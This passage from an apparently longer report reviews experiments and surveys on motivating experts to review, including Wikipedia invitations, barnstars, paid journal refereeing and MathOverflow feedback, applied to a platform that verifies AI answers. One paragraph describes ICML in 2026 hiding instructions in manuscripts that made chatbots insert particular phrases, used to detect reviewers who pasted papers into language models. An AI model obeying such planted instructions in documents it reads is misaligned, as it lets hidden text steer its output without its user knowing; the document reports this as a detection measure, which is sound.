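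Adding the promise of acknowledgement to the citation message didn't increase acceptance, which was 1.2 points lower with average readership and 1.7 points lower with high readership. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is the closest evidence on UQ's proposal to credit reviewers publicly, and it's discouraging, though no group received the promise of acknowledgement alone.

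The readership message made almost no difference either, but it was a weak test because it mentioned only "over 1,000" views, while the selected articles averaged about 14,000 a month. Readership may matter more when it falls sharply. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Chinese Wikipedia, in which overseas editors contributed 43 percent less after the government blocked the site in China. The block removed other editors as well as readers, so the drop may partly reflect the loss of fellow editors. A new verification platform has few readers and few contributors, so it may struggle to motivate experts for either reason.

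### From "yes" to a comment

Of the economists the team wrote to, 1,603 (40 percent) agreed to help. A second email thanked them and listed five or six articles. A link opened each article beside a text box, so nobody had to learn how to edit Wikipedia. Only 512 people commented on any article, which is 32 percent of those who agreed and 13 percent of those invited. Unread emails explain little of the drop in participation, because 1,001 people opened the list of articles but wrote nothing.

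None of the messages significantly changed what the economists contributed, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. About 560 people in each group opened the first email, and about 15 percent of them commented, so a difference between groups of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. If the citation message persuaded six more people in every hundred, and a third of them went on to comment, it would add only two points. Even so, some of the estimated effects on the amount of writing were positive and others negative, so the data don't suggest a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

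A model in the paper's appendix suggests why people might agree and then do nothing. An economist chooses an amount of work, y, to maximise

v(n)·f(y) + w(n)·y + r·(T − y) − c(y)/m

The first term is the value of improving an article that n people read, where f depends on everyone's combined contributions. The second is the personal benefit of contributing, such as a citation. The third is what the remaining time, T − y, is worth in other work. The last is the effort, c(y), divided by m. The variable m measures how well the article matches the economist's expertise, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. The work takes twice as much effort at m = 0.5 as at m = 1.

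Economists have to guess m when the first email arrives. A message about citations can raise the guess, but it doesn't change which articles the software finds. Economists learn the true m only when the list arrives, and some then find the work harder or duller than they had hoped. Others may have clicked "Yes" out of politeness or run out of time. The team didn't ask people why they dropped out.

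For a verification platform, the 13 percent contribution rate matters more than the 45 or 51 percent. At that rate, the hypothetical platform in *Models of capacity* would have to send about 78 invitations a month to get the ten recruits it needs. In a subfield with three qualified people, the chance that at least one contributes would be 34 percent. These figures are probably optimistic for hard AI answers, because the economists were volunteering for 10 to 20 minutes and a review may take four hours.

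Acceptance rates also depend on who sends the invitation and how. Two professors, one of them an economist, signed the emails to economists, and people who didn't reply received up to four reminders. In an unpublished experiment that Chen and colleagues mention, two members of the same team invited 9,532 psychologists to review Wikipedia articles, and 2 percent accepted. The team suspects that more economists accepted because the subject line and opening paragraph named each economist's field. But the experiments also differed in discipline and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of personal wording.

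The economists' responses only partly fit the expectation that career signalling matters less to established specialists. Chen and colleagues measured reputation by how often people had viewed the abstracts of an economist's papers. Compared with the least viewed economist, the most viewed was 10.5 percentage points more likely to refuse, 13.4 points less likely to ignore the email, and about as likely to accept. Well-known economists who agreed to help also tended to write slightly more. (The team also states that a one-standard-deviation rise in reputation increased refusals by 25 points, which is far too large to fit its own estimates.) These results give a platform no reason to avoid inviting prominent specialists.

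### Grading the comments

The economists wrote 1,188 comments. To grade them, the team trained 68 University of Michigan students who had studied economics. Three students independently read each comment alongside the article, counted the separate points it made, and rated its helpfulness and overall quality from 1 to 7. The team used the median of the three ratings. The students' reliability was 0.66 for quality and helpfulness and 0.86 for the number of points, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average quality rating was close to 4.

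These grades measure how useful a comment looks to someone who might revise the article. Each additional point raised the chance that editors used the comment by about 10 percentage points. But a student can recognise a clear and specific criticism without knowing whether it's right, and couldn't tell whether a reviewer had correctly judged a proof in a narrow subfield. A similar experiment on a verification platform would need other experts or seeded answers to grade the verdicts.

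Among the economists who commented, those who had read the promise of acknowledgement had roughly 50 to 60 percent greater odds of a higher quality rating than those who had read nothing about credit. People may take more care when their names will appear, or the promise may have attracted careful people. The second explanation is possible because the comparison leaves out everyone who wrote nothing, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. When the team counted people who wrote nothing as zeros, the difference disappeared.

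Mentioning citations also changed the content of the comments. In the average-readership condition, economists who had read the citation message recommended their own publications nearly three times as often as those who hadn't. Some of these recommendations were presumably good, since the team had chosen people who had published on the subject. The equivalent on a verification platform would be a reviewer who faults an AI answer for not citing the reviewer's papers, which may be a fair complaint but doesn't establish whether the answer is correct.

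After removing inappropriate comments, the team posted 1,097 on the articles' discussion pages. The volunteers depended on Wikipedia editors to act on their advice, and by December 2019, three years after the experiment ended, editors had worked only 114 of the comments into the articles. A published verdict on an AI answer, by contrast, is useful as soon as it appears, and a platform could mention this in its invitations.

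### The match between expert and article

Chen and colleagues found that economists wrote longer and better comments when the article was closer to their own work. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the words in two texts. Software counts how often each word occurs in the abstract of an economist's paper and in the article, which turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b. The similarity is

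cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose an abstract contains "auction" three times and "bidder" four times, ignoring all other words. An article with "auction" four times and "bidder" three times scores 24/25, or 0.96. An article with "auction" three times and "inflation" four times scores 9/25, or 0.36.

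Among economists who had agreed to help, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with about 18 percent more words per recommended article, counting articles they didn't comment on as zero words. For the comments they did write, the same increase was associated with roughly a quarter higher odds of a better quality rating. Comments were also longer when the economist had a better reputation or the article was longer, since longer articles offer more to comment on.

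However, these are correlations, because the team assigned the emails at random but not the articles. The software searched for each economist's keywords and recommended the articles that came up most often, so a low similarity often meant that Wikipedia had nothing closer. Economists with a close match may differ in other ways that affect how much they write, such as working on popular subjects and being used to explaining them to outsiders. They may also have a selfish reason to write, because economists recommended their own papers more often when the article was closer to their work.

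The University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content*, a press release about the experiment, goes further and describes a better match as increasing the length and quality of contributions. Its explanations are that specialists need less effort to comment on what they know, enjoy reading about it, care that the public gets it right, and like feeling competent. All are plausible, and the first corresponds to m in the model. But a causal test would require randomly assigning close matches to some people and looser ones to others.

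An earlier experiment came nearer to such a test, using SuggestBot, a program that recommends articles to Wikipedia editors based on their past edits. According to Chen and colleagues, its personalised suggestions led to nearly four times as many edits as random ones. This supports matching as a way to get more work done, though these people were already editors, and random suggestions are easy to beat. A platform that sends proofs to mathematicians would not choose recipients at random, so it should expect a smaller gain from better matching software.

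Shared vocabulary is also a less reliable sign of shared expertise in narrow fields. Two mathematicians may both write about "trees" yet be unable to follow each other's proofs. On a verification platform, software could list candidates, but someone who knows the field would probably have to choose among them, as the problem authors did when they suggested referees for Abouzaid and Srivastava.

### Barnstars for the most productive editors

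Unlike invitations, which bring people in, awards mainly affect people who have already contributed. On Wikipedia, any editor can thank another by posting a barnstar on their page. A barnstar is an image, usually accompanied by a short personal message. Editors who receive barnstars may contribute more afterwards only because active editors are more likely to receive them. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave barnstars at random to test whether the award itself makes a difference.

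A field experiment on the English Wikipedia tested the effect of barnstars, which are awards that editors give one another. Researchers took the most productive 1 percent of the 144,120 people who had edited in the previous month, then excluded administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar. They chose 200 of the remaining editors at random, gave barnstars to 100 of them, and followed both groups for 90 days. The median recipient was 60 percent more productive than the median editor without an award. Five recipients made no edits in that time, compared with 14 in the other group. Other editors later gave barnstars to 12 of the recipients but to only two in the other group, although the 12 had not been more productive than the remaining recipients.

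The 60 percent is the difference between recipients and editors without an award, not an increase over the recipients' earlier editing. By the end of the 90 days, the median recipient's edits came to 2.94 times the total for the month before the award, compared with 2.21 times in the other group. If both figures include the month before, they leave 1.94 and 1.21 for the three months afterwards, which gives the reported 60 percent difference. On that reading, the median recipient's monthly edits fell by about a third, and those of the median editor without an award fell by about 60 percent. Some decline was likely, because the researchers had selected people after an unusually busy period and volunteers leave all the time. The barnstar slowed the decline, which is valuable on a platform that struggles to keep its reviewers.

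In a follow-up published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt compared editors at three levels of activity, with 200 people at each level. The significance tests in the last column exclude editors who made no edits after the award date, since they may never have seen the award:

| Activity before the award | Made no further edits | Effect of a barnstar on edits |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 19 of 200 | Increase (p = 0.01) |
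| 96th to 99th percentile | 37 of 200 | No clear effect (p = 0.44) |
| 91st to 95th percentile | 67 of 200 | No clear effect (p = 0.24) |

The barnstar increased work only among the most productive editors. In the two less active groups, recipients were more likely to stop contributing than editors who received nothing. Perhaps an award for a modest amount of work seemed insincere or made recipients feel they had done their part, but the researchers didn't test these explanations. Even the "less active" editors were among the top tenth, so the results provide little evidence about people who contribute once or twice.

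The top group appears to be the 2012 sample, since it has the same number of editors and the same number who stopped. The follow-up therefore shows where the effect ends but doesn't independently confirm the 60 percent figure, which still comes from 100 barnstars.

### Awards for newcomers

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested purely symbolic awards on newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. The awards were assigned at random, so recipients hadn't previously done better work than the newcomers they were compared with. Chen and colleagues put the increase in retention at 20 percent in the first month and 12 percent in the second. Gallus reports that the effect lasted for four quarters after the first awards, much longer than the 90 days for which Restivo and van de Rijt followed their editors.

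These increases appear to be relative. If 30 of every 100 newcomers would normally still be active after a month, a 20 percent increase means six more people. That is worthwhile on a site with thousands of newcomers, since the award costs almost nothing, but a verification platform that recruits ten experts a month would keep fewer than one extra expert per month.

Gallus's result and the barnstars' failure among less active editors may not conflict, because the experiments differed in the language of the site, the award and the recipients. A newcomer may wonder whether the community wants their help, and an award shows that it does. An editor with a long record already knows how the community treats them, and may find a single barnstar unremarkable. If this explanation is right, a verification platform should thank people for their first review, which is also when they would get their first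 badge under the model of fixed thresholds in *Models of motive*. The evidence for thanking occasional reviewers later is weaker.

### Applying the results to UQ

Of UQ's proposed incentives, the invitation to askers has the best support. UQ needs no software to match askers with their own questions, and the experiment with economists suggests that people do more when the item is close to their interests. But the economists commented on subjects they had published on, whereas askers don't know the answers to their questions. A close match should therefore make askers more likely to reply, but not to judge the answer more reliably. UQ would do better to get verdicts from specialists who have published on the subject, and use the asker's reply to learn whether the answer addresses the question.

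Platforms might also include the AI answer in the first message, since only 512 of the 1,603 economists who said they were willing went on to contribute. Recipients could then see how much work was involved before agreeing. Fewer people might say yes, but the platform would spend less time waiting for those who never start. Nobody has compared this approach with asking for agreement first among expert reviewers.

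The award experiments give less support to badges. People can usually read the rule for earning a badge in advance, but the editors in the experiments hadn't been promised anything, so their awards could influence only what they did afterwards. A surprise letter of thanks from the platform would be closer to what the researchers tested. It would also have to arrive before most reviewers leave. Restivo and van de Rijt found gains among people who edited constantly, usually in much smaller pieces of work than a four-hour review, and UQ has few if any reviewers like that.

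A count of edits also doesn't measure their quality. This is tolerable on Wikipedia, because other editors can improve or remove a bad edit, but the same measure on UQ would count a burst of careless verdicts as a success.

The conditions for earning credit may therefore matter as much as the form it takes. Zaharie and Seeber (2018), in *Are non-monetary rewards effective in attracting peer reviewers?*, note that researchers had studied payments to journal reviewers far more than non-monetary rewards. They distinguish credit for agreeing to review, for completing a review and for doing it well. In the economists' case, credit for agreeing would have gone to 1,091 people who wrote nothing. Credit for completing a review would have excluded them. Only credit for good work would also exclude reviewers who guess, and it requires a test such as seeded answers.

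## Trials of payment, deadlines and obligation for reviewers

Refereeing for a journal is more like verifying AI answers than work on Wikipedia is. It's also easy to study, because journals record whom they invited, who replied and how long each report took, so editors can run controlled trials. The main difference is that referees get the request from an editor they may know, at a journal where they may want to publish, and a new platform for AI answers has neither advantage.

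### Deadlines, cash and publicity at an economics journal

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first group had six weeks to report, and the median referee took 48 days. The second had four weeks and took 36 days. The third also had four weeks, with a $100 gift card for meeting the deadline, and took 28 days. The fourth kept the six-week deadline but learned that the journal would publish each referee's turnaround time. This shortened the median review by only about two and a half days, though the effect was larger among tenured professors, who responded less than others to deadlines and cash.

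The shorter deadline saved more time than the gift card and cost the journal nothing. Neither had much effect on how many referees agreed to review, how good their reports were, or how quickly they reviewed for other journals.

Chetty and colleagues also followed the referees after the payments ended. Those who had been offered cash were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. They should have become slower if the money had destroyed their willingness to help. This is good evidence that a modest payment does no lasting harm among economists. However, these referees had long been used to reviewing unpaid, and volunteers on a new platform would not have that habit.

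A referee who reports after 28 days instead of 48 has probably worked the same number of hours. A deadline therefore changes the inputs to the formula for verification throughput only if it also makes people more likely to finish. It does shorten the wait for a verdict. It would also make it safer to let experts claim an answer, as suggested in *Models of motive*, because a claim that expires after four weeks can't block an answer for years.

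### $250 a review at a medical journal

Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, published in 2025, tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*. For six months from September 2023, the journal alternated between two-week blocks in which every invitation offered $250 for a review and blocks in which none did. The timing of the invitation decided who got the offer, so this was not full randomisation, but an editor couldn't reserve the money for reluctant referees. The results were:

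| | No payment | $250 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 47.8% | 52.7% |
| Led to a completed review | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| Median time | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance. The difference in completed reviews was only just statistically significant. It was smaller than the 9 to 11 points the trial was designed to detect, according to the supplement by Maslove and Cotton (2025), *Effect of incentives on peer review completion*. Some of the gain came after acceptance, since 94 percent of people who accepted a paid invitation finished the review, compared with 88 percent of those who accepted an unpaid one.

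The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. At the unpaid completion rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews. Payment therefore added about 31 reviews, and each cost more than $1,600 because most of the money went to people who would have reviewed anyway. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract by Cotton and colleagues, puts the cost of paying every reviewer at nearly $150,000 a year. Cotton told Chagas (2025), in *Peer review in the spotlight*, that the gains probably don't justify the expense for most journals, though they might in a pandemic.

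If the effect carried over to the hypothetical platform in *Models of capacity*, its 50 reviewers would settle 14.7 answers a month instead of 12.5. The platform would pay about $7,400 a month for this, or $3,300 for each additional answer settled.

Editors scored 62 percent of the reviews for quality. A score of 71 to 80 meant that the comments helped the editor reach a decision, and the designers expected most decent reviews to fall in that range. Only the top band, above 90, mentioned checking the data carefully or catching something important that others had missed. Catching missed errors is the main task for a platform that publishes verdicts on AI answers. The trial shows that payment didn't make reviews less helpful to editors, but it doesn't establish that paid referees found as many errors as unpaid ones.

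Cotton and colleagues compared paid and unpaid invitations, so their results don't show whether someone who had been paid $250 would later agree to review for free.

### Contracts, deadlines and pay at *Biology Open*

The largest improvement came from *Biology Open*, a Company of Biologists journal that changed several things at once in a pilot from July to December 2024. *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), an article from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes the terms. The journal signed contracts with 80 reviewers before it had manuscripts for them. Some worked as freelancers for £220 a manuscript and had one business day to accept or decline. Others received a retainer of £600 a quarter and had to review up to three manuscripts whenever the journal asked. Everyone had four working days to finish. The handling editor scored each review as 0,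 50 or 100, and a reviewer who scored 0 would not be paid or given further work.

The pilot covered 20 manuscripts, and every review scored 100. Authors waited 4.6 business days on average for a first decision, about a tenth of the usual time, according to the journal's editorial *Biology Open 2024*.

The journal sent all manuscripts handled by two of its ten academic editors through the paid scheme and compared them with those handled by the other eight, so this was not a randomised trial. A commentary on PREreview, a site where researchers review preprints, points out that the editors knew which reviews belonged to the pilot and may have rated them generously as a result. A scale on which every review gets full marks also can't show whether some were better than others.

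The pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, or £2,500 to £3,000 per manuscript. Reviewers received £16,820 of this. Most of the rest went on staff and on adapting the journal's software, and lawyers charged £5,815 for drafting the contracts. The PREreview commentary estimates that a permanent scheme would cost £500 to £1,000 per article. If a platform pays reviewers, their fees will therefore probably be only part of the cost, particularly in the first year.

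*Biology Open* made the freelance terms its normal route in the spring of 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives these figures for that year:

| | Conventional review | Contracted and paid |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| No reply | 39% | 13% |
| Completed after accepting | 87% | 98% |
| Average time to first decision | 37.7 working days | 5.5 working days |
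| Manuscripts accepted | 61% | 59% |

Multiplying the acceptance rate by the completion rate shows that 66 percent of paid invitations led to a review, compared with 20 percent of unpaid ones. The journal therefore had to send about 1.5 invitations for each paid review and five for each unpaid one. Editors also gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews.

However, the two columns aren't directly comparable. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that the journal used conventional review when it had no contracted reviewer with the right expertise or when a manuscript came from a sister journal. The conventional column therefore includes subjects in which reviewers were harder to find. The paid reviewers had also already agreed to work quickly, so their 67 percent resembles the second stage of the experiment with economists on Wikipedia, after the unwilling had dropped out. A fair comparison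 would count everyone the journal approached about joining the paid pool. The journal is still paying reviewers in 2026, so there is no evidence on what would happen if it stopped.

### Why similar fees had such different effects

At 2025 exchange rates, the £220 paid by *Biology Open* was worth about $290, not much more than *Critical Care Medicine* paid. Completed reviews per invitation rose by 8 percentage points at *Critical Care Medicine* and the wait fell by a day, compared with 46 points and more than six weeks at *Biology Open*. Selection probably explains part of the gap, and biologists may respond differently from intensive-care doctors. The terms also differed, because *Critical Care Medicine* added the money to an ordinary invitation, while *Biology Open* gave reviewers a contract, a day to reply, four days to work, and no payment for a late or poor review. Chetty and colleagues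 had already found that a deadline alone had a larger effect than a gift card.

None of the three journals tested whether a contracted pool with short deadlines would work without the fee, which is what a volunteer platform needs to know. A platform could try a version of this with little effort by asking experts once a year how many answers they're willing to check and in which subfields, then sending them only that many, in those subfields, with a deadline. But people might accept such terms only because they are being paid.

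The pilot's two contracts also offer a little evidence about obligation. The PREreview commentary notes that reviewers on retainer completed more of the reviews than freelancers did, despite being fewer in number. They had promised to take every request, which probably helped. Editors may also have gone to them first because the journal had already paid for their time.

### Experiments in which payment failed

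Economists who warn against small payments usually cite Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. In their first experiment, 160 students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. All received a fee for taking part. A quarter of them got nothing more, and the others also earned a sum for each correct answer. The average scores were:

| Payment per correct answer | Correct answers |
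|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

The smallest payment lowered performance, and the larger ones raised it. Tripling the payment from 1 shekel to 3 made no further difference.

The second experiment is more relevant to volunteers. In it, 180 school pupils went from house to house in pairs collecting for charity. Pairs who received no reward collected the most, 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were promised 1 percent of what they collected, paid by the researchers and not out of the donations, brought in 154, and those promised 10 percent brought in 219.

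According to Dessi and Rustichini (2011), Gneezy and Rustichini favoured an explanation based on what people infer about a task from the payment. Students who had received only a fee for taking part assumed that it covered a reasonable effort. Those offered 3 cents an answer learned the price of an answer and concluded that it wasn't worth much work. Unlike the model of Bénabou and Tirole in *Models of motive*, in which payment spoils a good reputation, this explanation applies even if nobody is watching. It also suggests that a platform that gives reviewers a small sum should present it as thanks or as expenses, and avoid quoting a rate per verdict.

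In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács tried to reproduce refereeing in a laboratory. They had 136 students play a 30-round game about trust. One player, acting as an editor, had 10 units of money and could send any part of it to an author. The experimenters tripled whatever the editor sent, and the author decided how much to send back. A reviewer rated the author's behaviour in an earlier round as negative, neutral or positive, and the editor saw the rating before deciding how much to send.

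With unpaid reviewers, editors sent 5.1 units on average and authors returned 6.9. When reviewers received a fixed payment worth 25 euro cents, editors sent 3.6 and authors returned 3.8. Without reviewers, editors sent 3.2 and authors returned 2.0, so paid reviewing was better than none but much worse than unpaid reviewing. The reviewers' standards help explain this. Unpaid reviewers gave a positive rating to authors who returned about a third of what they had, while paid reviewers were satisfied with a quarter or less.

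Another version of the game paid reviewers whatever the editor earned, which gave them a reason to be accurate. Overall, this worked about as well as not paying them, but cooperation declined in the second half of the game, whereas it improved among players with unpaid reviewers.

The result may not be an effect of payment. Each version of the game had one group of 27 or 28 students, who kept meeting each other in new combinations. If a few people in the fixed-payment group began by being lenient or greedy, the habit could have spread. Rating a number also took no effort or expertise. The experiment therefore shows how standards might slip when reviewing becomes a paid job, but not that they do slip among scientists reading a manuscript.

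### Higher prices on Google Answers

Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let people offer between $2 and $200 for an answer from researchers whom Google had selected for their web search skills. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008) tested whether a higher price on the site buys a better answer. The study took 100 real questions from a free library service, choosing ones where a rough answer was quick to find but a good one took work, and posted them with different combinations of price and tip. After Google's commission, and allowing for the chance of a tip, a researcher earned about $15.60 for a $20 question and about $23 for a $30 question.

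Higher prices produced significantly longer answers but not better ones. Researchers with better reputations gave better answers. Another experiment by Harper, Raban, Rafaeli and Konstan, which used invented questions, found that paying more did improve quality, so the effect of price on quality isn't settled.

An earlier analysis that Chen, Ho and Kim cite found that askers on the site gave higher ratings to longer answers. If length raises ratings and payment raises length, a bonus for reviews that readers rate highly would make reviews longer, perhaps without improving them.

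*The incentive structure in an online information market* analyzed 523 Google researchers and about 52,000 answers, and found that the expectation of a tip was the main predictor of how much the researchers took part. But they had applied for paid work, and the site had no unpaid official answers to compare with theirs, so the study can't show whether a fee drives volunteers away.

### Do the results conflict?

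Placed side by side, the experiments differ in almost everything except that somebody received money:

| Experiment | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty and colleagues | Economists' referee reports | $100 for punctuality, or nothing | Eight days faster, quality about the same |
| Cotton and colleagues | Medical referee reports | $250 or nothing | More reviews finished, same quality |
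| Gneezy and Rustichini | Students' test questions | 3 cents an answer, or nothing | Fewer correct answers |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | Pupils' charity collection | 1 percent of takings, or nothing | Less money collected |
| Bravo and colleagues | Students' ratings in a game | 25 euro cents or nothing | More lenient ratings, less trust |
| Chen, Ho and Kim | Web searches for strangers | Higher or lower price | Longer answers, same quality |

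The simplest explanation is the size of the payments. Those that did harm were worth cents, or a few shekels for an afternoon's collecting, while the payments to referees were in the hundreds of dollars. But whether a payment is small also depends on how long the work takes and who does it. If a review takes four hours, $100 is $25 an hour, which is little for a professor of economics, and it still sped up the reports. The gift card rewarded only punctuality, so the referees had no need to see it as payment for the review itself.

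The outcomes also differ, since the referee trials mainly measured whether and when people finished, which money can plausibly affect. None of the experiments with real referees found that payment improved what they wrote. So far, journals provide little evidence that a fee would make experts on a platform refuse, and none that it would make them more careful. *Biology Open* comes closest to an exception, with fewer low-scoring reviews, but it withheld the fee for useless reviews. An editor can recognize a useless review, but it is much harder to tell whether a verdict is correct when nobody knows the answer (see *Models of careful checking*), so a platform that copied the rule could enforce only the aspects of quality it can see.

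### What an expert's time costs

AI companies now pay for the kind of judgment that open platforms ask volunteers to give for free. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models in financial work. Both rates cover writing material as well as grading answers, and Mercor's average includes fields where qualified people are easy to find. Someone who can judge a proof in a narrow subfield of algebraic geometry could probably ask for more.

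Suppose a platform wants two reviews for each of 100 hard answers, and each review takes four hours, as in *Models of capacity*. That is 800 hours:

| | $85 an hour | $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers, two reviews each | $68,000 | $120,000 |
| 100 answers, half needing a third review | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| One answer, two reviews | $680 | $1,200 |

These sums leave out recruiters' commissions, staff and contracts, which made up about two thirds of the cost of the *Biology Open* pilot. They are also the cost per answer checked, and most answers will be refuted. If 11 percent are correct, the same share as among the questions people checked on UQ in 2025, finding each correct answer costs about $6,200 at the lower rate. In *Models of capacity*, one query to a strong model cost about $12, so checking an answer properly can cost more than fifty times as much as producing it.

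At *Biology Open*'s flat fee, the same 200 reviews would cost £44,000, or £55 an hour if they took four hours each. That hourly rate is below the commercial average, but reviewers still accepted two thirds of the invitations. They may have accepted less because the work was familiar and the journal's publisher is a non-profit.

At the commercial rate, a volunteer who reviews for two hours a month gives up at least $170 if the alternative is evaluating AI answers for a company, and the hypothetical platform's 50 reviewers together give up at least $8,500 a month. Not everyone has that alternative, because some universities restrict outside work and companies don't need evaluators in every subfield. The lost pay matters most to doctoral students and recent graduates, for whom $85 an hour is a lot of money. Tenured professors, who responded less to cash in the trial by Chetty and colleagues,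 may hardly notice it. A platform without a budget may therefore find it easier to keep senior experts than their hourly value suggests, and harder to keep young researchers with time to spare.

### Rules that oblige authors to review

Large AI conferences now penalize authors who neglect their reviewing duties. In 2025 the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) required authors to review if asked, and warned that it could reject the papers of anyone who reviewed irresponsibly. It then rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because an author had abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones. NeurIPS also threatened rejection that year and, as a milder penalty, stopped late reviewers from seeing the reviews of their own papers until they had finished reviewing.

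These penalties are much larger than any fee a journal has tried. An accepted paper can help a young researcher get a job, so losing one because of a co-author's careless review is a serious setback. But the organisers applied the rules to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group that didn't face the threat. The 19 rejections show that CVPR was willing to enforce its rule, but not that the remaining reviewers worked harder or found more errors.

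The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also obliges authors to supply reviewers, and an episode in 2026 suggests how this can go wrong. In March it rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had used language models to write reviews after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the manuscripts that made a chatbot insert particular phrases, and then searched the reviews for those phrases. This catches only people who paste in a whole manuscript and copy the reply without reading it closely, so more reviewers probably broke the rule than were caught. Volunteers may break such rules too, but someone who reviews only to keep their own paper from being rejected has a stronger reason to spend as little time on the review as possible.

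On a platform for AI answers, a compulsory review that consists of a chatbot's opinion would be worse than no review, because the platform would publish it as an expert verdict and nobody would look at the answer again.

### Making submitters review or pay

The equivalent rule would require anyone who submits AI answers to review other answers or pay for reviews. This is fair in principle, because the submitter creates the work. It would also slow submissions, which rewarding reviewers cannot do. At $680 an answer, GPT-5's developer would have had to pay about $60,000 for reviews of the 88 answers that passed UQ's screen. A large AI company could easily afford this, and would have a reason to submit only the answers it believed were correct.

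The main objection to making submitters review answers, raised in *Models of capacity*, is that they may not know the field. A developer could assign employees to meet its obligation, but they would mostly be able to judge answers about machine learning and programming, and most of UQ's questions are about mathematics.

Submitters may also have a conflict of interest. A developer gains when reviewers confirm its model's answers, and may gain when they reject a competitor's. Conference authors also review papers that compete with theirs, but they have thousands of rivals, so one harsh review helps them very little. Only a few companies compete on UQ's leaderboard, and one more confirmed answer could move a model up the ranking.

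Payment avoids the first problem and, with some care, most of the second. The developer could pay into a common fund, and the platform could choose the reviewers, pay them the same for either verdict, and withhold the model's name until they had finished. The fee would still exclude people the platform wants to attract. A mathematician who got a promising proof from a $12 query is unlikely to pay $680 to have it checked, and a student won't. Giving each person a few free submissions would solve this if the platform can stop people from opening extra accounts to get more.

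A rule requiring developers to pay works only if the platform's verdict is worth having, because a developer that refused could publish its answers elsewhere. Payment also can't make up for a shortage of specialists. If only three people understand a subfield, and a developer employs one and has a consulting contract with another, the platform can't get two independent reviews at any price.

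## Surveys and contribution records: what experts say and what they do

A platform that can't run a trial can still ask its experts why they contribute, or check its records to see when they speed up, slow down and stop. But people tend to give the reasons that make them look good, and activity records don't show people's motives. Researchers have combined the two methods on MathOverflow, the largest single source of UQ's questions.

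### What mathematicians said about MathOverflow

Tausczik and Pennebaker (2012), in *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community*, surveyed MathOverflow's users in September 2010, when the site was a year old. They emailed every active user whose profile linked to a personal website and gave a valid email address, and they advertised the survey on the site for four days. They received 401 completed surveys but don't say how many emails they sent, so the response rate is unknown. Of the respondents, 217 also gave their usernames, which let the researchers match their answers with their posts. The sample had written about 27.5 percent of all posts on the site, so it overrepresents the busiest users, which is an advantage for a platform that wants to know what keeps its main contributors.

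Respondents rated possible reasons for taking part. The averages were as follows, with higher numbers for stronger motives:

| Motive | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Getting information | 3.01 |
| Procrastination | 2.72 |
| Entertainment | 2.63 |
| Helping others | 2.30 |
| Developing relationships | 2.22 |
| Generating ideas | 2.04 |
| Building a reputation | 1.51 |

Reputation came last by a wide margin. Yet 82 percent of respondents used their real names on the site, and one said he was "hoping a potential employer sees that I have interesting things to say".

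Postdocs, lecturers and professors rated helping others more highly than students did. Consistent with this, they asked fewer questions and posted more answers, averaging 2.5 every two weeks compared with 1.4 among students, though they also found answering easier.

The effect of seniority varies by platform. Stvilia, Wu and Lee (2018) studied online systems where researchers maintain profiles, answer questions and endorse each other, and found that junior researchers were more engaged than senior ones. A profile mainly benefits its owner, which may explain why people early in their careers put more into it.

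### What made them answer again

Tausczik and Pennebaker then looked at which kinds of feedback came before further answers. They checked whether each user ever posted another answer after their first. They also divided the year into two-week periods and tested whether feedback in one period predicted the number of answers in the next.

An answer's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was the strongest predictor in every analysis. The odds that someone would answer again were 47 percent lower if their first answer received a downvote and 36 percent higher if the asker accepted it. Tausczik and Pennebaker conclude that reputation matters more to mathematicians than mathematicians say it does. They found no sign that a high score mattered less to professors than to students, although *Models of motive* suggested that established specialists have little left to prove.

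However, mathematicians also learn from a high score that their answer was useful, which people who only want to help would like to know. The contradiction between the survey and the records may therefore be smaller than it looks. Comparing different periods for the same user rules out the explanation that some people are always better and busier than others. But it doesn't rule out good spells, in which someone has time to write several strong answers and then keeps going. Feedback also explained only 4 to 8 percent of the variation in later activity.

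Users posted slightly fewer answers after periods in which their answers had drawn more comments. But among answers that did receive comments, disagreement preceded more activity, while agreement made no difference. Software measured disagreement by counting words such as "no" and "difficult", so even a polite note that an answer hadn't helped could score highly. Tausczik and Pennebaker suggest that contributors want someone to take their work seriously, even if that person disagrees. If they are right, a detailed objection from a second expert may do more to keep a reviewer than several thumbs-up. That would suit a platform that already needs two reviews of each answer.

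### What professional fact-checkers think of unpaid crowds

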